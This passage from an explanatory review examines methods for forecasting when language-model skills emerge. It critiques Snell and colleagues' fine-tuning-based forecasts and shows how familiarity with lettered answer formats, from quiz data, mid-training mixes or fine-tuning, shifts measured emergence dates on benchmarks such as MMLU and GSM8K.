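| 1,000 | 2.37 | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 25% | 32% |
| 5 (few-shot prompt) | 2.05 | 25% | 25% |

Neither checkpoint does better than chance when prompted with five examples. But in the fine-tuned scores, the bend moves to a lower loss as the data shrinks, and the forecaster uses the formula to extend this trend to a bend at about 2.05 nats. The forecaster then predicts when the run's loss will reach that value.

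This treats five examples in a prompt like five fine-tuning examples, although a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. This step has no theoretical justification, but the exact number doesn't seem to matter much. In the invented example, doubling it to 10 moves the bend by only 0.05 nats, and Snell and colleagues found that moderate changes had little effect on the accuracy of their real forecasts.

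The forecast extrapolates far beyond the fine-tuning data, however. MMLU has no proper training set, so the researchers fine-tuned on its 14,042 test questions and measured accuracy on the separate validation questions. Their smallest subset was a sixteenth of the data, just under 900 questions, and the forecast is for five. On the formula's logarithmic scale, the distance from 900 to 5 is almost twice the range covered by the fine-tuning data.

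The method also takes many fine-tuning runs. MMLU takes 78, because each of six checkpoints is fine-tuned on the full dataset and on two random draws of each of six smaller sizes. CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, takes 189 by the same calculation. These totals exclude the runs for choosing the learning rate and other settings.

### Results on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA v1 model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All three sizes were trained on a trillion tokens. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CoLA and CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge). The "actual" bend in the table comes from fitting the first formula to the few-shot scores of all three sizes.

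| Benchmark | Forecast bend | Actual bend | Error | Forecast's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813 to 2.003 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825 to 1.869 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781 to 1.843 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712 to 1.804 |

All four errors are below 0.1 nats, the limit Snell and colleagues set for a successful forecast. The intervals were less accurate, containing the actual bend on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA but missing it on MMLU and CoLA. On CoLA, the skill appeared before the interval began, which is more worrying than a late appearance for anyone using the forecast as a warning.

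The intervals missed in two of four cases, which doesn't support Snell and colleagues' description of them as calibrated. Their sampling procedure was also unstable until they tuned the temperature, a setting that affects how widely the samples spread. They chose the largest value at which the most common sample still agreed with the best fit, so the width of an interval depends partly on this choice. A different method, which refits the formula to resampled data, missed on the same two benchmarks.

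An error of 0.1 nats is also large. It is the difference in loss between Meta's 13-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models, based on values that Snell and colleagues took from a published graph. If doubling the number of training tokens lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, a forecast that is off by 0.1 nats gets the emergence date, measured in training tokens, wrong by a factor of four.

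The test was also easy because a crude rule could have passed it without any fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues mention that three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were already past the actual bend on GSM8K, at a loss of 1.984, but none were past the one on CoLA, at 1.833, so the last checkpoint's loss must lie between those values. A forecaster who put the bend 0.075 nats below that loss would have been within 0.1 nats on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA. Choosing 0.075 takes hindsight, but a rule this simple still should not be able to pass.

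### How far ahead the forecasts reach

A harder test is to remove the later checkpoints and see whether the forecast is still accurate. Snell and colleagues did this, and the table gives the forecast errors in nats and the lead they claim for each benchmark. The lead is the compute of the earliest model past the bend, divided by the compute of the most advanced checkpoint used in the earliest successful forecast.

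| Latest checkpoints removed | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |
| Claimed lead | 3.9 times | 4.3 times | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |

Only six of the 16 forecasts with checkpoints removed were within 0.1 nats. On CommonsenseQA, removing a single checkpoint made the method fail. The MMLU result is the strongest, because the forecasts stayed accurate until the third checkpoint was removed.

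The lead of 3.9 on GSM8K is less certain. It relies on the forecast with four checkpoints removed, which succeeded although the one with three removed had narrowly failed. Only these two forecasts used only checkpoints from before the bend. The forecasts with fewer removed add little support because they include checkpoints slightly past the bend. Those checkpoints scored below 3%, so nobody would have recognised this at the time.

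The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects the forecast's accuracy. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of each size and normally used both. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast had an error of 0.035 nats with one set of samples and 1.557 with the other. In the second case, the 90% interval was far from the actual bend, so it didn't indicate that the forecast had failed.

A forecaster might notice an error that large if the forecast puts the bend at a loss the model has already passed, because the model would still be scoring at chance. But if the actual bend is at 1.8 nats and the forecast puts it at 0.8, the skill looks far beyond any model the developer plans to train. Repeating the fit with different samples and checkpoints would probably expose many such failures, and it takes little extra compute once the fine-tuning runs exist.

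Forecasting is much easier once a skill has begun to show. Snell and colleagues forecast emergence in models with about four times the compute. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance from models with a thousandth of the compute, which covered problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit, with an average error of about two percentage points. They predict accuracy directly from compute and argue that predicting loss first compounds the errors of two predictions. However, they exclude runs that score less than five points above chance, which are the only runs available before a skill emerges.

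Snell and colleagues tested whether a small model's checkpoints can predict emergence in larger models, but not whether a run's early checkpoints can predict emergence later in the same run. The method should apply there too, because the bend occurs at a loss that any of these models can reach. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so a fourfold lead in compute would mean making the forecast about a quarter of the way to emergence. A direct test would fit the formula to early checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compare the forecast with that model's later scores.

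### A forecast that nobody can check

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, using finished LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With a few-shot prompt, the two smaller models solved 0.04% of the problems and the largest solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the bend towards weaker models. Extrapolating to two examples, the number in the prompt, placed the bend at a loss of 1.361 nats, about 0.14 below the largest model's loss.

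They then converted this loss into a model size using a curve fitted to the four LLaMA 2 sizes. The result was about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of 244 to 509 billion. Resampling the data gave a wider interval of 225 to 830 billion. Neither interval seems to include the uncertainty in the conversion curve, which has three constants fitted to only four data points.

The forecast remains untested because checking it would require a much larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2, and Meta never released one. Later models that can solve such problems can't be used as a test, because their training data differs. The experiment does show, as Snell and colleagues say, that fine-tuning also shifts the bend on a harder task and in larger models.

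### What fine-tuning adds besides the skill

Fine-tuning on a task also teaches the model what an answer looks like and which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, without any arithmetic. Snell and colleagues noticed that the floor of the curve rose after fine-tuning and attributed this largely to such trivial features. They therefore added a term to the formula:

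Perf = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B + Δ × F,

where F is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a prompted one. If the floor is 25% for prompted models and 27% for fine-tuned ones, Δ is 2 points. The term also lets the researchers include the chance-level scores of the prompted checkpoints in the fit, which tell the formula that the few-shot bend still lies ahead. It made only a small difference to the accuracy of the forecasts.

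Δ corrects for a benefit that is the same at every checkpoint and for every amount of fine-tuning data, but the benefit of familiarity with the answer format may vary. Suppose a checkpoint at 2.4 nats can't learn to use lettered options from 1,000 examples, but one at 2.3 nats can. If both have already learned some of the answers, only the second's score will reflect it, and the formula will place a bend between the two. That bend would mark when the model became able to learn the format rather than when it acquired the knowledge.

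After fine-tuning on all the CoLA training data, every checkpoint had already passed the bend, including one from only 10 billion tokens into pretraining. With a few-shot prompt, the bend came far later, at 1.833 nats. It is hard to tell why. The model may have learned a lot of grammar early on but not yet been able to use it to choose the right label from a few examples. Or it may have learned much of what it needed to judge the sentences from the fine-tuning data.

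The actual few-shot bends on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA are within 0.02 nats of one another, although the tests cover exam subjects, everyday knowledge and grammar. All three ask the model to choose a label, while GSM8K, which asks for a worked solution, has an earlier bend. This pattern would fit the models learning to use labels from a prompt at around 1.82 nats. But Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the larger models had emerged and the 3-billion-parameter model had not, so the bends had to be fairly close together. In the models that Du and colleagues trained, GSM8K also started to improve at about the same loss as the exams with lettered answers, which counts against this explanation.

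Snell and colleagues also found that changing the prompt alone doesn't reproduce the shift. On MMLU, the bend was in nearly the same place whether the prompt had five examples or none. Prefix tuning, which places a learned set of numbers before the prompt and leaves the weights alone, improved models already past the bend but didn't move it. Low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change, moved the bend about as far as full fine-tuning did, even in its most restricted form. So moving the bend seems to require changing the weights, though perhaps only in a simple way. Fine-tuning could just as easily be teaching models to match answers with letters as teaching them the subject.

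### Surfacing a skill or speeding it up

Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues similarly ask whether fine-tuning in general creates new capabilities or only modulates existing ones. Answering this for a particular checkpoint requires tests that distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it.

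The few-shot forecast predicts when a prompted model's score will rise, so it can be checked against the scores of later models. Its success on MMLU would count just as much if the shift came entirely from learning to use the answer letters.

What the forecast means depends on whether fine-tuning brings out an existing skill or teaches a new one. In the invented example, a checkpoint at 2.3 nats beats chance after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, but prompting doesn't work until 2.05. If the skill already existed, the model had it by 2.3, and 2.05 is the loss at which a short prompt becomes enough to reveal it. If fine-tuning taught the skill, 2.05 may be closer to the loss at which the model acquires it in pretraining. A safety researcher may care more about 2.3 in either case, because anyone with the weights and 1,000 examples can get that performance from the checkpoint.

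It also affects whether the forecast will hold if the training data changes. Suppose the shift mostly reflects learning the answer format, and the developer then adds many multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. The few-shot score could rise well before the forecast date without a matching gain in knowledge. A forecast from the early checkpoints would miss this because the formula has no term for how much of the format the model will see later.

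The method may also be less useful for skills that consist of many parts. Snell and colleagues note that fine-tuning on limited data often fails to improve a model's general abilities, and that agents may have to combine many skills. If no practical amount of fine-tuning raises any checkpoint's score above the floor, researchers have no bend in the curve to extrapolate from, and can't tell whether the skill would emerge much later in training or is one that fine-tuning doesn't bring out.

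### The extension to SWE-bench

The 2025 paper *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the method to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in software projects. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%. According to the abstract, the fitted formula had an R² of 0.95 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen, with typical errors of 2.22 and 1.02, presumably in percentage points.

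These figures show that the formula describes how performance improves with more fine-tuning data, but they don't test whether it can predict how a later or larger model will perform. The abstract claims that the results suggest how larger models will behave, but it gives no forecast for a specific larger model and no result from one. Blind guessing also almost never works on this task, so a baseline of 5% means at least one of the models could already do some of it.

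Using a single finished model from each family would create a more basic problem. All the scores for that family would then come from the same pretraining loss, and the data couldn't determine where the bend is. In the invented example, at a loss of 2.1, these two sets of constants give exactly the same score for every amount of fine-tuning data:

| A (points per nat) | k | a | C | Few-shot bend |
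|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.83 |

Both fits could have an R² of 1, yet their forecasts differ by 0.22 nats, more than twice the error that Snell and colleagues allow. Telling them apart would require scores from a second checkpoint with a different loss. Adding the other model family wouldn't help, because Llama and Qwen have different training data and tokenizers, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

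It's also uncertain whether software engineering skills emerge suddenly enough to need this method. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) proposes a test that compares a model family's gains with a straight line. In its example of 100 code-repair problems, the gains fitted the line, so the paper classed them as non-emergent. This task differs from SWE-bench, but a forecaster can extrapolate from the ordinary scores where progress is gradual.

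No independent group seems to have published an attempt to replicate the original four forecasts. The OpenLLaMA checkpoints are public, so other researchers could repeat the fits with new random samples. They could also try benchmarks on which the bend lies further beyond the last 3-billion-parameter checkpoint, where a crude guess would no longer pass.

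## How answer formats enter checkpoints and move the measured date

Snell and colleagues deliberately taught their checkpoints an answer format by fine-tuning them. A model can also learn a format during pretraining, either by chance or because its developers added questions and answers to the data. If this happens partway through a run, the test score can jump even though the model has learned nothing new about the subject. If it happens before the first checkpoint, researchers may not see a rise in the score that they can date.

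### From knowing an answer to giving its letter

Letter scoring requires a model to pick the right option and then give its letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this second ability symbol binding. In their example, GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order. When they swapped pizza and French beans, "A" still had the highest probability. GPT-3's choice followed the letter rather than the food, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans.

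To measure symbol binding, they ask the same question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and record which option the model picks each time. The score is

agreement = (orders in which the model picks its most common choice) / (all orders).

A model that always picks the same option, whichever letter labels it, scores 100% even if that option is wrong, while a model that always answers "A" scores 25%. A model that guessed at random each time would score about 35%, because some option would be picked more often by chance, so a score of 30% is no evidence of binding. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the larger of two InstructGPT models, both of which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

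That further training had very different effects on accuracy under the two formats. These are the results on 500 science questions, taking the best of three cloze scores for each model:

| Model | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Codex is GPT-3 after more training on Python code. If someone treated the two as checkpoints of one run, they would measure a gain of 8 points with cloze scoring and 42 with letter scoring. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches symbol binding because programs constantly look things up by name or by position in a list. Code can't be enough on its own, though, since training the much smaller GPT-2 on it brought no notable improvement.

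In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) test symbol binding with questions that need no knowledge. The prompt reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink with letters. Every model they tested could write the color itself with 100% accuracy, so any mistake on the lettered version comes from the format. On checkpoints of Olmo 0724, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000, but some later checkpoints still did badly on harder tests.

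If that model used the same batch size as the first OLMo release, about 4 million tokens, those steps correspond to 320 to 400 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the letter-scored MMLU result for the closely related OLMo-7B-0424 rose above chance at about 400 billion tokens. This is fairly good evidence that the rise on MMLU marks when such a model learns to use the letters, but it isn't conclusive because nobody seems to have run both tests on the same checkpoints.

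Symbol binding also develops gradually. At 100,000 steps the model ranked the correct letter first by only a small margin, and it needed much more training to give that letter nearly all the probability. A test that compares the four letters' probabilities would therefore give an earlier date than one that requires the model to write the letter. The margins were still smaller on harder questions at the end of training.

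Models seem to learn the usual answer labels in particular. When Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced A to D with Q, Z, R and X, the instruction-tuned Olmo model still favoured A to D in its middle layers, although those letters were not in the prompt. It switched to the new labels only in the last few layers.

### Routes into a checkpoint

Web pages with quizzes or old exam papers can teach the format without anyone intending it, and filtering can increase their share. DCLM, a widely used web collection of 3.8 trillion tokens, was filtered with a classifier trained on instruction-following data and popular posts from a forum for simple explanations, according to *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025). Pages that resemble questions with answers are presumably more likely to pass such a filter. Walsh and colleagues took 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's first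 training stage from DCLM. They list no instruction data for that stage, but the model may still have seen quizzes.

In mid-training, the format enters openly. The pool from which Walsh and colleagues drew OLMo 2's mid-training data contains:

| Source | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|
| FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers | 17 billion |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 1.26 billion |
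| GSM8K training problems | 2.7 million |

The list for the first stage includes none of these. A jump in scores on a letter-scored exam or GSM8K at the start of mid-training could therefore simply reflect the new data. That data contains few GSM8K problems, but they have exactly the same format as the test.

Other developers introduce such data earlier. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) name Qwen, MAP Neo and Olmo 1.7 as models with instruction data in their pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Olmo 1.7 is an earlier name for OLMo-7B-0424, so the date of 400 billion tokens comes from a model with instruction data in its pretraining. A run without that data might have given a later date.

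Developers can also favor a format indirectly by choosing their data according to benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give Gemma and Llama 3 as examples. If the benchmark uses letters as answers, a data mixture that teaches the model to answer with letters will do well, even if nobody looks at what the documents contain.

Worked examples in the prompt introduce the format at test time and can change the measured date, because a checkpoint may fail without them and pass with five. Robinson and colleagues found that examples improved agreement across the models they tested, with an especially clear effect on GPT-3. Two researchers who tested the same checkpoints with different numbers of examples could disagree about when a skill emerged.

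Answer formats enter checkpoints most directly through fine-tuning. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers had too small a budget to wait for letter scoring to improve during pretraining. They had another model write about 380,000 multiple-choice questions with varied labels and punctuation, which made up roughly 16% of the fine-tuning data. They based the questions only on documents already in the pretraining data. This minimizes new facts, though the questions may still have taught the model things it had read but not retained.

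### A simple model of the measured date

A deliberately crude model shows how familiarity with a format can shift an emergence date. It is an illustration and not a fit to any data. K is the chance that a language model knows the answer to a question, and F is the chance that it can express an answer it knows in the required format. In all other cases it guesses among four options, so

accuracy = KF + 0.25 × (1 − KF) = 0.25 + 0.75 × KF.

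If K is 0.4 and F is 0, accuracy is 25%. When quiz data raises F to 1, accuracy jumps to 55% without any new knowledge. The table compares two invented runs that acquire the same knowledge at the same time. The first run's data includes quizzes from the start, while the second run's developer adds them just after 2 trillion tokens.

| Tokens | K in both runs | Accuracy, quizzes from the start | Accuracy, quizzes added later |
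|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 0.20 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 trillion | 0.30 | 47.5% | 25% |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.36 | 52% | 25% |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 | 55% | 25% |
| 2.5 trillion | 0.40 | 55% | 55% |

With a threshold of 30%, neither run's result shows when the model learned the subject. The run with later quizzes gets an emergence date between 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens, although its knowledge did not change in that interval. The run with early quizzes is already at 40% at its first checkpoint, so its date is left-censored, meaning that it crossed the threshold at some unknown point before that checkpoint.

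A forecaster who fitted a method to runs with later quizzes would learn to predict the data schedule. The quizzes would appear at the same step for every new seed, so the forecasts would be accurate, and any internal change that followed the arrival of the quizzes would look like a precursor of the skill. The forecasts would fail if the developer moved the quizzes to another part of the run.

A low threshold such as 30% makes this worse, because accuracy reaches it when KF is only 0.067. If K is 0.4, an F of 0.17 is enough, so even slight familiarity with the format can lead to an emergence date being recorded. A model that has fully mastered the format passes the threshold when it knows one answer in 15.

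Letter scores measure only the product of knowledge (K) and command of the format (F). The same curve could come from K rising while F stays fixed, or from F rising while K stays fixed, so separating them requires a second kind of test rather than more checkpoints.

Real models differ from this picture in several ways. A model that hasn't learned the format may favor one letter, so its score depends on how often that letter is correct. Tempting wrong answers can push the score below 25%. K and F also aren't independent, because models learn some facts from the same quizzes that teach them the format. The small margins that Wiegreffe and colleagues found on hard questions also suggest that a model expresses an answer less reliably when it is less sure of it.

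### SmolLM2 and the six-trillion-token delay

Ben Allal and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on about 11 trillion tokens. It did not rise above chance on letter-scored MMLU until the second training stage, which ran from 6 to 8 trillion tokens.

The model had almost certainly learned much of the material long before then. In trial runs, the team trained models of the same size on 350 billion tokens of web text. The one trained on the mixture later used for SmolLM2 scored 37.0% on MMLU, presumably under cloze scoring. The exam therefore gives a clear signal before 350 billion tokens in one format and after 6 trillion in the other, at least 17 times as many. The comparison is rough because the trial runs lowered the learning rate towards the end, which usually improves scores, while SmolLM2's was still at its peak.

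*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* treats this as evidence that small models struggle mainly with the format, not with the knowledge or reasoning. Ben Allal and colleagues conclude instead that long training can give small models abilities usually associated with large ones. Both can be right if the ability that took so long to learn was answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

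Neither explains why the change came when it did. The team altered the data at 6 trillion tokens:

| Share of the data | 0 to 6 trillion tokens | 6 to 8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 90% | 75% |
| Code | 10% | 20% |
| Mathematics | none | 5% |

The share of code in the training mixture doubled just as the letter score began to rise. If Robinson and colleagues are right that code teaches symbol binding, the new mixture may have caused the rise or brought it forward. The timing may also be a coincidence. Continuing the run from 6 trillion tokens with the old mixture would have helped to settle this, but Ben Allal and colleagues report no such comparison. They could afford only one full run, which cost about $250,000.

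Short training trials at that stage showed that a larger share of DCLM slightly improved letter-scored MMLU, so the team raised DCLM from 40% to 60% of the web text in the next stage. Earlier trials had the opposite result. After 350 billion tokens, training on DCLM alone gave 35.5% on MMLU, while training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, gave 37.5%. This difference would make sense if educational pages teach more of the subject matter and DCLM more of the format, though the two comparisons come from very different points in training. The change in data is also a problem for forecasters, because the developers made it in response to the score being forecast.

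SmolLM2's mathematics results show that a jump caused by the data schedule can still be real learning. The average mathematics score rose from 7.3 to 22.1 in the final stage of training, from 10 to 11 trillion tokens. The team had saved its best mathematical data for this stage and raised mathematics to 14% of the mixture. It also added about 200 million tokens of text derived from GSM8K's training problems, or 0.02% of the data. Much of the gain probably came from better mathematical ability, with some help from familiarity with the test's format. The date of either kind of gain depends on when the developers chose to add the data.

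Others have had the same trouble scoring models by answer letter early in training. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, TII's web page for a competition in early-stage evaluation, reports that a variant of MMLU gives a much stronger signal than the letter-scored original for models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters.

### Labels without the skill

A model can also learn to produce answers of the right form long before it can choose the right answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study this with invented labels. Each line of the prompt pairs a sentence with a label, such as "The omelet was folded over melted cheese" with "foo" and "a wonderful, heartfelt film" with "bar". The last line has only a sentence, such as one about a steak, and the model has to supply "foo". It can't have memorised the answer, because "foo" has nothing to do with food outside the prompt.

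Most of the paper is about how finished models of 3 to 4 billion parameters do this. At each label, the model stores what kind of sentence came before it. Attention heads in later layers then find the labels whose stored kind matches the new sentence and copy them. This is a form of symbol binding with arbitrary words in place of letters.

To see when these abilities arise, Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and five of the 7-billion-parameter one, spanning training from a few tens of billions of tokens to about 4 trillion. Each prompt contained four solved examples. Half of the prompts used two labels twice each. The rest used four labels once each, which makes simple repetition less useful.

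| Behavior | 1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | From the first checkpoint, 21 billion tokens | From the first checkpoint, 42 billion tokens |
| Usually withholds a label when none repeats | By 839 billion tokens | From the first checkpoint |
| Prefers the label that fits the sentence when none repeats | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

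So the smaller model gave labels from the beginning but never learned to choose them by meaning. If a tester counted any label from the prompt as a sign of the skill, both models would seem to have it at the first checkpoint, and the date would be left-censored. If the tester used only prompts without repeated labels, the smaller model would even seem to lose the skill, because it gave a label on 60% of these prompts at 315 billion tokens and on 13% at 839 billion.

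The evidence for the larger model's date is weaker than it looks in the table, because each result comes from only 30 prompts. At 630 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model got 20 of the 30 right (67%). If the score compares just two labels, as the paper's main measure does, guessing would do that well about 5% of the time. The model also scored the correct label higher by an average of 0.86 nats, and still scored it higher on average at 3.9 trillion tokens, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

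Of the studies here, this one comes closest to a timing test that an answer format could spoil. It shows that F in the simple model has two parts, because a model must produce an answer of the right form and also connect the right answer to its label. A model may be able to do the first at the earliest checkpoint but not yet the second. The study doesn't show format leakage, because its labels are arbitrary and a model can copy a repeated word without having trained on quiz data.

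Gao and Gao also tested six checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, all of which scored at chance on the task. They rightly conclude that the order in which the abilities arise can't be inferred from these scores, because the model would score at chance if it lacked either the ability to recognise the kinds of sentence or the ability to attach labels to them.

### Older and newer models after the same preparation

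The strongest evidence that exposure to a test's format changes apparent emergence comes from a comparison of finished models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and grouped them by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. They chose this date because around then developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the date by a few months made little difference.

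They fitted accuracy A with

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is pretraining compute, r is the chance level, and c is the log compute at which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Afterward, the newer models' advantage was half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance to well above it.

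The researchers also reproduced the advantage using only older models, by fine-tuning copies of the larger ones on the same data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger margins than the newer models had. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

These results alone don't prove that the newer models' advantage came from the format. Fine-tuning on 600,000 solved problems may have closed the gap by teaching older models mathematics that the newer ones already knew. This remains a serious alternative explanation for GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have better evidence for multiple-choice tests, because they could ask the same questions in two formats.

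They used two tests that evaluators normally score by cloze. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. They rewrote both in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options, and also tested the models on MMLU by cloze. The table shows the newer models' advantage in percentage points.

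| Test | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring | Letter scoring after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were much better only when the questions had lettered answer choices. If they had known more science or had more common sense, some of that should have shown under cloze scoring, where the difference was small and not significant on any test. The HellaSwag result is especially convincing because fine-tuning the older models on MMLU preparation data removed an 11-point gap, and answering exam questions can't have taught them much about everyday scenes.

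A flat score can hide gains from more compute. Pythia models of every size scored at chance on MMLU, but after fine-tuning they followed almost the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Pythia's training data, the Pile, probably contains little that resembles the test, while Qwen 1.5's includes instruction data. This suggests that Pythia scored at chance at least partly because of the format.

### What became of apparent emergence

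If the point at which accuracy starts to rise depended mainly on knowledge, a small amount of practice with the test task shouldn't move it much. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far it moved in the older models by testing them several times during fine-tuning. These are the results for MMLU:

| Fine-tuning examples seen | Compute at which accuracy starts to rise, in operations | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
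|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

After 64,000 examples, accuracy started to rise at about 1/23 of the original compute. The threshold moved from roughly the size of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of the 410-million-parameter one. Accuracy had seemed to stay flat for a long stretch and then rise suddenly, but now it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The pattern on GSM8K was similar.

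The sudden rise on MMLU remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score, the continuous measure that Du and colleagues had also used. Cloze scoring gave a smoother trend even with accuracy as the metric. In this case, the answer format contributed more to the apparent jump than the pass-or-fail scoring did.

The forecasts by Snell and colleagues rely on the same kind of shift. If the results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues apply to the models used in those forecasts, the MMLU forecast may largely predict when a model can learn from a short prompt to answer with letters.

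It is less clear how far the date would move within a single training run, because all the models in this comparison had finished pretraining and the intermediate measurements came from fine-tuning. For a model of fixed size, a 23-fold shift would move an emergence date from 300 billion tokens to about 13 billion, but results from finished models may not carry over to checkpoints, and the true shift could be much smaller. A researcher could measure the shift by giving every checkpoint of a Pythia run the same fine-tuning and then dating the emergence of MMLU performance again.

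### Leaked answers, practice on the task and format alone

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the practice they study "training on the test task". It is different from leaking the test itself, and it covers more than the answer format. The question about the Earth's core shows the difference:

| Problem | Example of the training data | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test answers | The same question, with "iron" marked as correct | The score on that question |
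| Training on the test task | Other science questions with lettered options | The use of letters, and possibly science |
| Format leakage alone | Lettered questions about colors that the text has just stated | The use of letters |

Leaked answers can't easily explain the pattern in the comparison. A model that had memorised the answers to ARC should also do better when the same questions come without answer letters, and the newer models did not. If the leaked copies included the letters, a model might have memorised only those, but then the older models could hardly have caught up by training on other questions.

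It is harder to separate training on the test task from leakage of the format alone. The fine-tuning data consisted of real questions on real subjects, so it could have improved both knowledge and the ability to answer with letters. The difference between cloze and letter scoring suggests that the format accounts for most of the effect on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. There is no such comparison for GSM8K, where practice with worked solutions could teach a model arithmetic as well as how to lay out its steps and mark its final answer.

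The usual precaution against leaked answers, finding and removing training passages that overlap with the test, doesn't protect an emergence date from either of the other problems. Walsh and colleagues used a version of FLAN already checked this way, and Ben Allal and colleagues checked their new mathematics data against GSM8K and MMLU by looking for shared runs of 13 words or word pieces. A new question with four lettered options passes both checks because its wording isn't in the test. So a developer can truthfully report that the training data contains no test questions, even though it includes millions of examples that show the format for answering them.

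## Separating knowledge of the format from the skill

To separate a model's skill from its ability to use the answer format, researchers can score the same questions in several formats, add control tests, train every checkpoint on the format before testing it, or measure how much a checkpoint has to learn before it passes. Any of these methods can still give a misleading emergence date.

### The same questions with and without letters

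The easiest check is to score each checkpoint with both letter and cloze scoring. If the letter score jumps while the cloze score stays level, the model has probably learned the format. If both scores rise, it has more likely learned something about the subject.

The choice of format matters even for finished models. *Models Know Models Best* tested 22 models, including several from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without worked examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy on six of its eight benchmarks.

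| Test | Letter scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
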